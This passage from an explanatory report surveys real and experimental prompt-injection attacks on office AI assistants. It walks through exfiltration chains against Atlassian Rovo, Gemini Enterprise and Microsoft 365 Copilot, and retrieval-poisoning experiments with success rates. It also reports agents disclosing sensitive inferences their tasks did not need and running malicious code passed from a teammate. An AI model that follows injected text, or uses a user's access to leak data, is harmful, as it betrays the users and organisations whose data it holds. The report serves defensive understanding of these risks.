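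The study also used a fixed user request, so the attacker in effect knew in advance what the victim would ask. All the prompts were in Korean, and the researchers noticed that small differences in tone could change the outcome. The study shows that a leak was possible in a widely used product, but not how often one would happen to people asking their own questions.

According to the log, ChatGPT sent the birthday on 3 February 2026, six days after OpenAI described its check on web addresses. An address containing an invented birthday is unlikely to have been on the public web already, so the check should have stopped the request or produced a warning. Yang and colleagues don't discuss the check. It may have been missing from the part of the product they used, which is the gap Rehberger worried about, or it may have failed.

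Images were still a problem that spring. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso in May 2026, reports that when ChatGPT summarised a web page, it could display images and working links that an attacker had placed there. Loading an image revealed the user's internet address, some browser details, and when the answer appeared. This confirmed that somebody had read the summary, but it was far less than Rehberger's server received in 2023, because it included none of the user's words. The false security alerts that Permiso got ChatGPT to show were probably more dangerous, though the user still had to follow a link or scan a code.

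OpenAI couldn't reproduce the issue in Permiso's first report. It classed a revised version as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of someone else's earlier report.

### What limited the damage

In most of these cases, an attacker could steal little. Bing Chat could expose one page and one chat, and Yang and colleagues extracted a single invented fact from the assistant's memory. Slack AI had access to far more data, but an attacker could obtain only what it retrieved for the victim's own question.

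The attacks also had few stages. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacks in 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 into up to seven stages, from the attacker's entry to the final harm. The Bing Chat attacks had three: the text got in, it overrode the model's instructions, and data left. None of the 2023 attacks on the list lasted beyond the session or spread to other users, though Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated both in their mock application. The Slack AI attack counts as having four stages because the planted message stayed in the workspace, where later searches could find it again. The number of stages measures complexity, however, and an attack with few stages can still do great harm.

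Information could leave in only a few ways, each through a component the developer controlled. Microsoft could stop leaks through Bing Chat's images by allowing images from only four addresses, because the chatbot rarely needed pictures from anywhere else. An assistant that must open arbitrary web pages, send mail or share files is harder to confine.

Slack AI's users could avoid the leak by not clicking the link. But messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack often fetch a link to show a preview of it, and PromptArmor has since warned that this sends the same kind of request as a click. If an agent replies inside such an app, the data can leak before the user has read the message.

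## What changes when one assistant can combine many sources

People connect an assistant to several services because many tasks need all of them. To prepare a user for a client meeting, the assistant needs the time from the calendar, the last offer from the mailbox and the current price list from the file store. It should also notice if the offer and the price list disagree, which no single service could detect. Before discussing the risks, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* that an agent with many tools and one shared context can complete tasks that no single tool could handle.

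The assistant also reads a stranger's email in the same context as the price list. In the Slack AI attack, everything happened inside Slack until the user clicked a link. An assistant connected to mail, files and the web has more places to search and can contact outside servers itself.

An assistant that combines many sources is also harder to check for leaks of private data. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out that the operator of a simple chatbot could look for private data in one place, the final answer. An agent may expose data earlier, in the searches it runs, the details it passes to a tool or the notes it writes to memory.

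### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can't steal data if any of the three is missing. If an assistant reads private files and sends mail but never reads anything an outsider could have written, an attacker has no way to instruct it. If it reads strangers' web pages and contacts other sites but has no access to private data, there is nothing to steal. If it reads private files and strangers' emails but can't send anything out, an injection may still take effect, though the data stays with the user.

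That last assistant is safe only from data theft. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) measured the risk that remains after such a restriction by comparing two versions of a program that writes medical reports, using five models and 500 attack trials. The redesigned version withheld capabilities that the task didn't need, and no attack on it disclosed a patient record. But planting false material in the program's reference documents still succeeded in 10% of trials, down from 31%, and injecting text into data fields succeeded in 25%, down from 42%. A wrong clinical conclusion can hurt a patient even if no data leaves the hospital. Meta's Rule of Two, a later design rule, covers both communication and actions that change something.

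A mailbox supplies two parts of the trifecta. It holds the user's private correspondence, and anyone who knows the address can add to it. If the assistant can also send mail, that one connector supplies all three parts. Willison gives another example of a single tool with all three, GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools. An assistant using it could read public problem reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes that might contain the private code.

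Willison lists 17 cases in which researchers reported such attacks on real products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat's images. This fix requires one company to control the whole product. A user who adds a mail connector from one maker and a web tool from another may assemble the trifecta from parts that were each acceptable alone, and neither maker can see the combination.

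The route by which data leaves is also the hardest part of an attack to rule out. *RovoBlast* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes one of the company's earlier attacks, in which the assistant had no internet access. Data still escaped through trusted services and the user's browser, much as it did in the image attacks of 2023. Developers therefore have to consider everything that handles the assistant's output.

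*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is more cautious than Willison. It recommends treating any system that mixes untrusted content with instructions and private data as high risk, unless strong controls cover where content came from, what it can mix with and who authorised its use. This applies whether or not there is a known way for data to leave the system. Developers have often overlooked such routes, so this seems the better starting assumption for an assistant with many connectors.

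### Counting the paths

An attack path through an office assistant combines one untrusted source, one private data store and one way to send data out. For example, a calendar invitation could lead the assistant to open a file and email its contents. The number of possible paths is the number of sources times the number of stores times the number of ways out, so it grows quickly as each of these numbers increases.

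| | Without web access | With web access |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted sources | Incoming mail, invitations, shared files | The same, plus web pages |
| Private stores | Mailbox, calendar, files, memory | The same |
| Ways out | Sending mail, sharing a file | The same, plus web requests |
| Paths | 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 |

Web access doubles the count because it adds both a source and a way for data to leave, even though it may be a single switch in the settings. Adding a private store that no outsider can write to, such as a payroll database, would raise the first count only from 24 to 30. The count is zero if any factor is zero, which is Willison's point.

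Most of the 24 paths exist only because one assistant does everything. Suppose three assistants without memory handled mail, calendar and files, and each could use only its own service. The mail assistant would have one path, from incoming mail through the mailbox to outgoing mail. The file assistant would also have one, and the calendar assistant would have none, because it could neither send mail nor share a file. This would leave two paths in total, but none of the three assistants could prepare anyone for a meeting.

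The count is the number of paths that somebody should check, not the number of working attacks. It also doesn't measure probability, so an assistant with 48 paths isn't twice as likely to leak as one with 24. The paths differ greatly in how easily an attacker could use them, because anyone can send an email but only people with editing rights can change a shared file. They also overlap, so taking away the assistant's ability to send mail would remove 12 of the 24 at once.

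*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) shows that possible paths can far outnumber real flaws. Skills are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. The study audited 1,566 routes by which text in a skill might reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file, and confirmed 104 vulnerabilities, or 6.6%. Those routes run through a program's code and are much more specific than the 24 paths in the table, so the 6.6% rate should not be applied to them. The tests also used permissive settings with no one present to approve actions. Even so, the 104 confirmed flaws matter because an attacker needs only one.

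### What reasoning adds to access

An ordinary search program with the user's password could open the same files, but someone would have to tell it exactly what to look for. A language model can find the relevant material from a vague request, whatever the file is called and wherever it is stored, so an injected request can be vague too.

When researchers at Varonis asked Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, what it could read, it listed Atlassian's own products, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases, uploaded files and other sources. A model can be wrong about its own access, but the researchers then extracted data from three of the connected sources. An attacker can also leave the choice of data to the model. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the model selected the most sensitive information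 in its context.

A model can also combine facts that reveal little on their own. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) illustrates it with public posts. Someone shares a conference's acceptance email with the name hidden and mentions that it is their first paper. Another post praises the food near campus and shows the city. By combining these posts with the conference's published list of accepted papers, an agent may be able to work out who the person is.

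Qiao and colleagues define the risk for an agent that uses several tools. Let I be the user's request, S a sensitive conclusion that the task doesn't require, and o₁, o₂ and so on the results that the tools return. The case counts if no single result supports the conclusion but some set M of at least two results does:

(I, {oᵢ}) ⊬ S for every i

(I, M) ⊢ S for some M

Here ⊢ means "supports with high confidence", as judged under a fixed set of criteria. In one example, a user asks for a weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a recent search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It infers that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

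The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 1,000 invented tasks of this kind, with no attacker involved. On average, the models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Four of the models, run again with their reasoning mode on, still disclosed it 81.4% of the time. Telling the models to be careful helped only a little.

The experiment's design accounts for part of that very high figure. Qiao and colleagues built each task backwards from a secret and put a fragment of it in every record the agent needed, so, as they acknowledge, the result doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. Not every disclosure is harmful, either. The benchmark checks whether the conclusion appears in the final answer, and an answer about the user that only the user reads may hurt nobody. Still, the experiment shows that models tend to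 mention what they have worked out, even when the task doesn't call for it.

Facts can also leak while the agent is still working. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that alternate between a company's private documents and web searches. In one example, an agent searches the web twice for a company's growth in online traffic in 2020. It then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and includes that figure in a third search, for a different part of the task. Someone who sees all three searches could guess that traffic grew by 15%, even though none of them states it.

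The researchers built 1,001 chains of questions from invented company files and a fixed collection of web pages. A second model, which saw only the agent's web searches, tried to infer private facts. They counted a leak if the second model got at least one fact fully or partly right.

| Version of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Chains solved | Chains with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
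| Trained only to do the task better | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to do the task and avoid leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training for success alone made the agent search more and reveal more. Training that also penalised leaks kept nearly all of the improvement in success, so how much an assistant reveals when it combines sources depends partly on its training. The absolute figures are less certain. When Claude Opus 4.7 tried to infer the facts and judged the results on 100 of the chains, it found more leaks for all three versions (52.0%, 75.7% and 14.3%), in the same order. Gurung and colleagues also assumed an observer who sees every search for a task in sequence, as a search provider might, but most attackers would see less.

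In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) included an attacking agent that questioned several other agents, each holding a table that was harmless on its own. One table might link customer numbers to names and another link them to purchases. By combining the answers, the attacker inferred the secret in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. That is close to an upper limit, because the researchers gave it a correct plan and used invented data. Useful and harmful combinations can begin with the same questions. When the researchers had the other agents consider what a questioner might be trying to learn, the agents blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive queries, but success on legitimate tasks fell from about 65–76% to 53–62%.

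An agent can also carry out several steps in a single run, such as searching one service, using the result to search another, combining the findings and sending them somewhere. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls attacks that use such sequences "emergent" because the harm comes from the combination of authorised actions and not from any one of them. A check that looks at each action separately may find nothing wrong, since reading a ticket and opening a web page are both allowed.

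Researchers have demonstrated these abilities, but not all together. Injected text has led real products to search more than one store and send out what they found. In simulations, agents have combined harmless facts to reach sensitive conclusions. It is reasonable to infer that an injection could make a live assistant work out something that no document states and send it to an attacker, because the assistant would be using the same abilities it uses for its user. However, none of the three experiments on combining facts involved a prompt injection. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its kinds of data under one privacy policy, so there is no good estimate of how often such an attack would succeed.

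### Inherited permissions

An assistant can usually read everything its user can. According to Atlassian's *Power teamwork with AI built responsibly*, Rovo uses only what the user may open. Microsoft applies the same rule to Copilot. However, Rovo can draw on other Atlassian products and connected services as well as the program the user is working in.

Inherited permissions stop an employee from using the assistant to read a colleague's restricted page, but they don't limit the assistant to the data a task needs. When a user asks it to sort a list of tickets, it can also read every unrelated document the user can read. Lahjouji and Colaco count this excess access among the reasons that agents are hard to secure, because a misdirected agent can reach all of it.

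Files that someone has shared too widely are a particular problem. Suppose a personnel department accidentally gives the whole company access to a salary list. Nobody may open it for years, because nobody knows it is there. An assistant that searches by meaning could find it the first time an employee asks about pay, without any change in access rights, and an injected instruction could use the same search.

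Atlassian promises to respect the permissions in connected services "as long as they are set accordingly", and advises organisations to review what a service contains and who has access before connecting it. When an automation rule starts a Rovo agent, the agent reads with the permissions of the user named in the rule, who may not be the person whose action triggered the rule.

Aim Labs, a security research group now part of Cato Networks, uses the term *LLM scope violation*. Ravia, who leads the group, says one occurs when an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to a breach of least privilege, the rule that a program or person should have only the access their job requires. An outsider whose email gets at internal files this way is exploiting the assistant's permissions, using it as a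 confused deputy.

Ravia classes this as a kind of indirect prompt injection. He wants a separate name for it because narrow categories help engineers build specific protections, as they did for one type of memory error in ordinary software. The term is also useful because it focuses on scope. A filter has to judge whether an email looks like an attack, and a well-written attack may not. A rule about scope would instead depend on where the text came from and which data it affects.

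But the definition depends heavily on consent, which is hard to establish. Suppose a client emails to ask for a price, and the user asks the assistant to draft a reply. The user wants this outsider's email to lead the assistant to the private price list. The assistant would have to know that the user had agreed to share the client's price but not the discount offered to another client in the next row.

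### Atlassian Rovo, August 2026

Rovo works across Jira, where teams track tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. Organisations can connect it to more than 50 other services. Varonis attributes Rovo's usefulness to this breadth, because the assistant can search all these sources, answer questions from them and carry out tasks.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, follows one attack from start to finish:

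1. The user uploads a document that contains a hidden injection and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets.
2. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence.
3. Under the influence of the injection, Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's server and opens that address.
4. The attacker reads the contents in the server's log.

Rovo didn't ask for approval before opening the address. A user who came back to the chat later would see the suggested changes to the tickets but no trace of the leak.

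The attack worked even though the organisation in the demonstration had switched off Rovo's web search. According to PromptArmor, that setting did not disable a separate tool for opening web pages, and nothing stopped the tool from opening an address that Rovo had just composed. An administrator who used the settings page to list the ways data could leave would have wrongly left this one out.

The attack in this demonstration extracted Jira tickets and Confluence documents. PromptArmor adds that an attacker could take anything Rovo can read, including data from connected services, but its example doesn't show that. Varonis provides better evidence for the claim. It found a different flaw in Rovo that let an attacker put text into the chat when a user clicked a prepared link. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* reports that the researchers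 extracted Confluence pages, Jira tickets and personal data from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, which Rovo reached through a connector. Atlassian fixed the link flaw on 8 July.

PromptArmor described a leak "across an Atlassian tenant", meaning one customer's whole area. The Hacker News (2026) is more exact, reporting that the attacker gets what the signed-in user may see and doesn't bypass anyone else's permissions. A new employee's access might expose little, while a manager's could expose most of the company's plans. The Hacker News also questions the label "zero-click", since the user has to give Rovo the poisoned document and make a request. Neither security company reported that criminals had used its method, and PromptArmor gives no success rate.

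PromptArmor had reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and gave it a case number. PromptArmor wrote again in June and July, and published its findings after hearing nothing more. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that Atlassian had closed this route.

Atlassian did comment to SecurityWeek that month, for the article about the link flaw. A spokesperson said the company was working with customers on protective controls and investing in further solutions. The spokesperson called prompt injection an industry-wide problem for AI systems and noted that, for an attack to work, a user with access "must provide untrusted content" to Rovo. The spokesperson also compared the attack to phishing and advised customers to verify that content comes from a trusted source.

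That advice suits uploaded documents, though people can't easily check a file for text they can't see. It is much less useful to a company that runs its help desk on Jira, where outsiders write the tickets. In June 2025, Willison (2025) drew attention to a demonstration by Cato Networks against another Atlassian product, its MCP server. An outsider filed a support ticket containing an injection, an employee used an AI tool to handle the ticket, and the injection took effect with the employee's permissions. The employee was reading strangers' tickets as part of the job and hadn't brought in a suspicious file from elsewhere.

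## How an attacker's text reaches the assistant

In PromptArmor's attack on Rovo, the user uploaded the document that contained the injection. An attacker who can't rely on a user to upload the injection has to leave it where the assistant will look, and it then has to enter the assistant's context.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What makes the assistant read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone who has the address | A search on a matching subject, or a request for the newest messages |
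| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can invite the user | A look at the day's events |
| Web pages | Site owners, contributors, commenters | A web search, or a page the user has open |
| Shared documents | Colleagues and partners with access | A search across files |
| Tickets and web forms | Customers, often any visitor | An employee's request to deal with the case |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | The software supplies them so that the model can choose a tool |
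| Tool results | The supplier, and whoever wrote the data the tool returns | The model's own call to the tool |

Any of these can also feed the assistant's memory, which may bring the text back in a later conversation.

### Mail and web pages

Whether the assistant reads a stranger's email depends on the user's request. If the user asks for a summary of the newest messages, the software selects messages by date, so it includes one that has just arrived, whatever its topic. If the user asks what the team agreed about a delivery, the software runs a search and includes the stranger's email only if it matches the search.

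On the web, an assistant reads search results or pages the user has open. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can view the current page, click, type and move between pages using the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anyone who can add text to a page the user visits can therefore expose the assistant to that text.

Injections already appear on ordinary websites, but they are rare. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight pages in a million. Site owners wrote 81% of the injections, people contributing to someone else's site (for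 example, with a job advertisement) wrote 18%, and commenters wrote 2%.

Many of the owners were trying to protect their content from AI systems or to detect bots, while others wanted to improve their reputation. In a slightly larger set that added results from two other search services, about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise such pages, the models rarely followed the injected instructions. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and it fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. These figures cover crude and familiar wordings. A search for known phrases would miss an attack written as ordinary prose, so the true number of injections is probably higher.

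### Documents, tickets and forms

Many companies let outsiders write directly into their internal systems. In September 2025 the AI security company Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* identifies the entry point as Web-to-Lead, a common feature that takes what visitors type into a company's web form and saves it in the customer database. The attacker's text had no effect until an employee asked the agent an ordinary question about that visitor. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Noma said the flaw could have affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

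*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that customers' support tickets and product reviews may feed the knowledge base a chatbot answers from. One planted document could then affect every user whose question retrieves it. A filter that inspects only what users type would miss the document.

### Tools and their suppliers

A tool's maker can get text into the assistant's context without the assistant searching for anything. The maker writes the tool's description, which the software has to give the model before the model can choose the tool. Chu notes that a malicious MCP server could hide instructions in the description, and that an agent couldn't distinguish such a server from a legitimate one.

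Connector makers often change the text that their connectors add to the model's context. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracks 2,517 connectors that were live between mid-May and the end of June 2026. In that time, their makers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and 283 connectors began to add their own instructions after ChatGPT introduced a field for them. The maker of the Aleph connector instructs the model to send it feedback whenever a tool gives poor results, and PromptArmor warns that this feedback could include data the user was working with.

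These were ordinary product updates, not attacks, but users rarely got a notice or a new request for consent. (PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such updates.) A company that examined a connector in May could have been using quite different text by July. A dishonest supplier, or someone who had broken into a supplier's systems, could make changes in the same way.

Tool results may contain text from several authors. For example, an email tool returns whatever the user's correspondents wrote. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service. Such a connector may give Claude another model's account of material that a stranger wrote.

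Some attacks reach the assistant through a browser extension rather than through text. In July 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that another browser extension could trigger tasks built into Claude in Chrome (also called Claude for Chrome), such as reading the user's mail, although by default the user still had to approve them. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a related attack that researchers at Forever Security demonstrated in September 2026 on AI features in five browser products, including Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. In both cases the attacker first needed an extension running in the victim's browser.

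### How retrieval ranks documents

An office assistant may have thousands of emails and files to choose from. To search them by meaning, the software uses an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the request, and then scores each document against it, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, D) = q · D / (‖q‖ ‖D‖)

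Here q and D are the lists for the request and the document, and ‖q‖ and ‖D‖ are their lengths as vectors. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. Only the few documents with the highest scores enter the context. If the software takes five, a planted text P gets in only if

sim(q, P) > sim(q, D₅)

where D₅ is the genuine document that would otherwise have come fifth.

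This looked like a serious obstacle for attackers, because an injected instruction usually has little to do with the user's request and should therefore score badly. Most earlier experiments avoided the problem. Some researchers made the newest email malicious and had the user ask about the newest email. Others built the whole collection around a single malicious text. These tests show how a model responds to an injection it has received, but not whether an ordinary request would have retrieved it.

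### Tests with realistic collections

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested whether retrieval would select one malicious document from a realistic collection in response to an ordinary request. They used 11 standard collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, on subjects including finance, medicine and science. For each of 100 requests per collection, they added one malicious document and checked whether it ranked in the top five. The attacker knew the request and could run texts through the embedding model, as any paying customer can, but could not see the model's inner workings or the other documents.

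Injected text never reached the top five results in any collection unless the researchers had adapted it to the request. Adapted text got there almost every time in seven of the collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in harder ones such as MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages. With commercial embedding models, preparing a text for one request cost 21 to 76 US cents.

How closely the genuine documents matched the request visibly affected whether the attack succeeded, but the size of the collection did not. In one medical collection where the attack never failed, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the request of about 0.64. In MS MARCO, the corresponding figure was about 0.75 where the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 where it failed. An attacker's text can therefore reach an assistant most easily on subjects about which its user has few good documents.

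Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* also measures how planted text competes with clean documents. Researchers planted false but authoritative-sounding articles for web search agents to find. In controlled tests, the agents returned the attacker's answer for about 80% of queries. They still did so for nearly a quarter of queries when the collection held more than 100,000 clean documents.

Using a stronger embedding model did not protect against the attack. Chang and colleagues tested the attack on eight embedding models, from small open ones to commercial ones, using a collection of financial questions. It nearly always succeeded when they had prepared the text for the model in use, but was less reliable when they had prepared it for a different model. The retrieval rate fell to 10% in the worst pairing they mention, and averaged 74% for texts prepared with the most widely transferable model.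 An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a company uses may therefore fail.

Retrieving the malicious text is not enough for an attack to succeed, so the researchers also tested complete email agents. They took a mailbox from the published emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and had a model write ten questions the mailbox's owner might often ask. For each question, they added one malicious email. In one set-up, a single agent could search the mail, look up contacts, send messages and run code. In another, several agents divided the work. The table gives the results for one version of the attack, averaged over five runs.

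| What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent gives a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| A single agent sends a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| A single agent passes the injection on by email | 18% | 64% |
| A single agent runs a program that steals access keys | 2% | 22% |
| A team of agents runs such a program | 80% | 36% |

Retrieval selected the malicious email in at least 98% of cases in every row, so the large differences arose after that step. When GPT-4o worked alone, it ran the openly dangerous program in only 2% of attempts, but it more readily carried out what looked like routine email work. In the team, it ran the program in 80% of attempts, which is the paper's headline figure and applies only to this arrangement. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code had no reason to be suspicious because it received the code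 from a teammate and never saw the email.

The mailbox also seems to have been an easy target, so ranking may never have been much of a barrier for an attacker who can write to it. An older, cruder technique got its email into the top five every time in four of the five GPT-4o tests, and 56% of the time in the fifth. The same technique succeeded only about 20% of the time on ArguAna, one of the harder standard collections.

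Chang and colleagues' results on retrieval are likely to hold up better than their results on whether the model follows injected instructions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much less likely to follow familiar injections, as Choi and colleagues found with GPT-5.2. Retrieval ranking depends on an embedding model that only measures similarity, so training the assistant's main model to resist injections does not change the ranking.

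The attacker in the study also knew each question in advance. When the researchers reworded the requests, retrieval fell by less than ten percentage points in most collections, so a real attacker wouldn't need the exact wording but would still have to guess the subject. The study covered only search by embeddings, while many products add other steps that could block a planted text.

One such step is to cut documents into short chunks before ranking them. Another is reranking, in which a second model reorders the best matches by how well each answers the request. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing attacks lost much of their effect in a system with both steps. Chunking broke up text that had scored well as a whole, and the reranker ranked coherent passages that answered the question higher. But attacks that the researchers designed for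 these steps were considerably more successful, so chunking and reranking mainly stop attackers who haven't prepared for them.

Other products use hybrid search, which combines similarity in meaning with keyword matching. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), an attacker who knew two randomly chosen words of each query could get planted text into the hybrid results for 39.5% of 162 long scientific queries. That test also measured only retrieval, not whether a model would have followed the text.

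Newer assistants also search more than once for a single request. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that splits a complicated request into parts and keeps searching until it has enough material. This helps with questions that no single document answers. It probably also gives a planted text more chances to be selected, because each search ranks its own set of competing documents.

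### GeminiJack, December 2025

Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for large organisations, can search a company's Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other parts of Google Workspace. On 8 December 2025, Noma Security published an attack on it called GeminiJack, which needed only an ordinary shared document, email or calendar invitation.

SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* gives an example from Noma in which an attacker shares a Google Doc about budgets that contains an injection. Later, an employee asks Gemini Enterprise to show the company's budgets. Retrieval selects the attacker's document along with the genuine ones, and the model follows the injected text as well as the employee's request, so the employee still gets the information they wanted. The model also searches the connected mail, calendars and documents for whatever the attacker specified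 and sends the results out through an image in its answer, much as happened with Bing Chat in 2023.

"Zero-click" is a fair description because the employee never opened the document and may not have known it existed. The attacker didn't have to choose a victim, since any employee who had access to the document and asked about budgets could have set off the attack.

The ranking step gave little protection because the document was about the subject of the question. By contrast, the unadapted texts that never reached the top five in Chang and colleagues' tests contained only an instruction unrelated to the request.

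The attacker's document needed to be in only one of the connected sources. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma's explanation that an organisation chooses in advance which sources the system may search, and that the system can then access them for every query. A question about budgets could therefore lead to a search of private mail that the employee had not asked for.

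Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that Google had mitigated the vulnerability. Most accounts say Noma reported it in June 2025, though SecurityWeek says May. The two companies had resolved the issue by November. *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

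Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval system and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product for building search services. Noma's post says the fix addresses the underlying confusion between instructions and content. Nobody has found a general solution to that problem, and outsiders cannot check the claim. In SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, said that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Google may have made the model better at ignoring instructions in retrieved documents, or it may only have closed the path that Noma used.

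## How data gets out: Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 to 2026

GeminiJack sent data out through an image, as Rehberger's attack on Bing Chat had done in 2023. Researchers have also used images to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and later used files that Copilot created and code that it ran. They published the five attacks as EchoLeak (June 2025), SearchLeak (June 2026) and ReLeak (December 2026), which covers three of them. Security researchers call each attack a chain because it works only if several weaknesses are present at once.

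### EchoLeak, June 2025

Copilot answers a question by searching the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, SharePoint sites, Office files and Teams chats. Only a company's employees can use it, but Ravia points out that anyone can send those employees an email. In January 2025, Aim Labs built a working attack that began with such an email, and reported it privately to Microsoft.

The attack took effect only when the recipient asked Copilot about a related subject and Copilot retrieved the email. In the example in Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak*, the user asks about earnings reports, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's message together with company data. The data then left through the address of an image in Copilot's answer, and the user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Earlier versions had required the user to follow a link or accept an invitation to a SharePoint site, but the researchers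 eventually removed both requirements.

The attacker could take anything in Copilot's context at that moment. According to Ravia, this included the whole chat so far, whatever Copilot had fetched for the request, and details such as the names of the user and the company. Copilot could search more data than this, so what the attacker could take depended heavily on what the victim asked, as with Slack AI.

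Like Bing Chat, Copilot could load images only from a list of permitted addresses, most of them Microsoft's. Such a list protects data only if requests sent to Microsoft addresses stay with Microsoft. In the EchoLeak attack, a Teams service passed the request on to the attacker's server. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, describes this as a Microsoft service fetching the stolen data on Copilot's behalf.

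Ravia lists four protections that failed: a filter for injected instructions, the removal of outside links from answers, the list of permitted image addresses, and the references to an answer's sources. Because the references failed, Copilot could use the attacker's email in an answer without mentioning it.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Next Web reported its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. After initial repairs in early spring, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) notes that Aim withheld the details until the flaw was fixed. Microsoft said that no customers were affected and that it had no evidence anyone had used the attack.

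Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack before the fix, and thought it very likely that any organisation using Copilot had been at risk.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* attributes the description "first zero-click AI vulnerability" to the researchers. Rehberger's image also loaded without a click, but only after the user opened a prepared web page. EchoLeak needed only an email in the mailbox and an ordinary question about work. Aim Labs gives no success rate for the attack, so it's unclear how often an ordinary question would have triggered it.

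### SearchLeak, June 2026

A year later, the security company Varonis published an attack on Copilot's search feature for businesses. In *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), the injected text is a request that the attacker writes into a link. When a user clicks the link, Copilot opens and carries out the request. The attack requires this click, but it doesn't require Copilot to retrieve a planted document.

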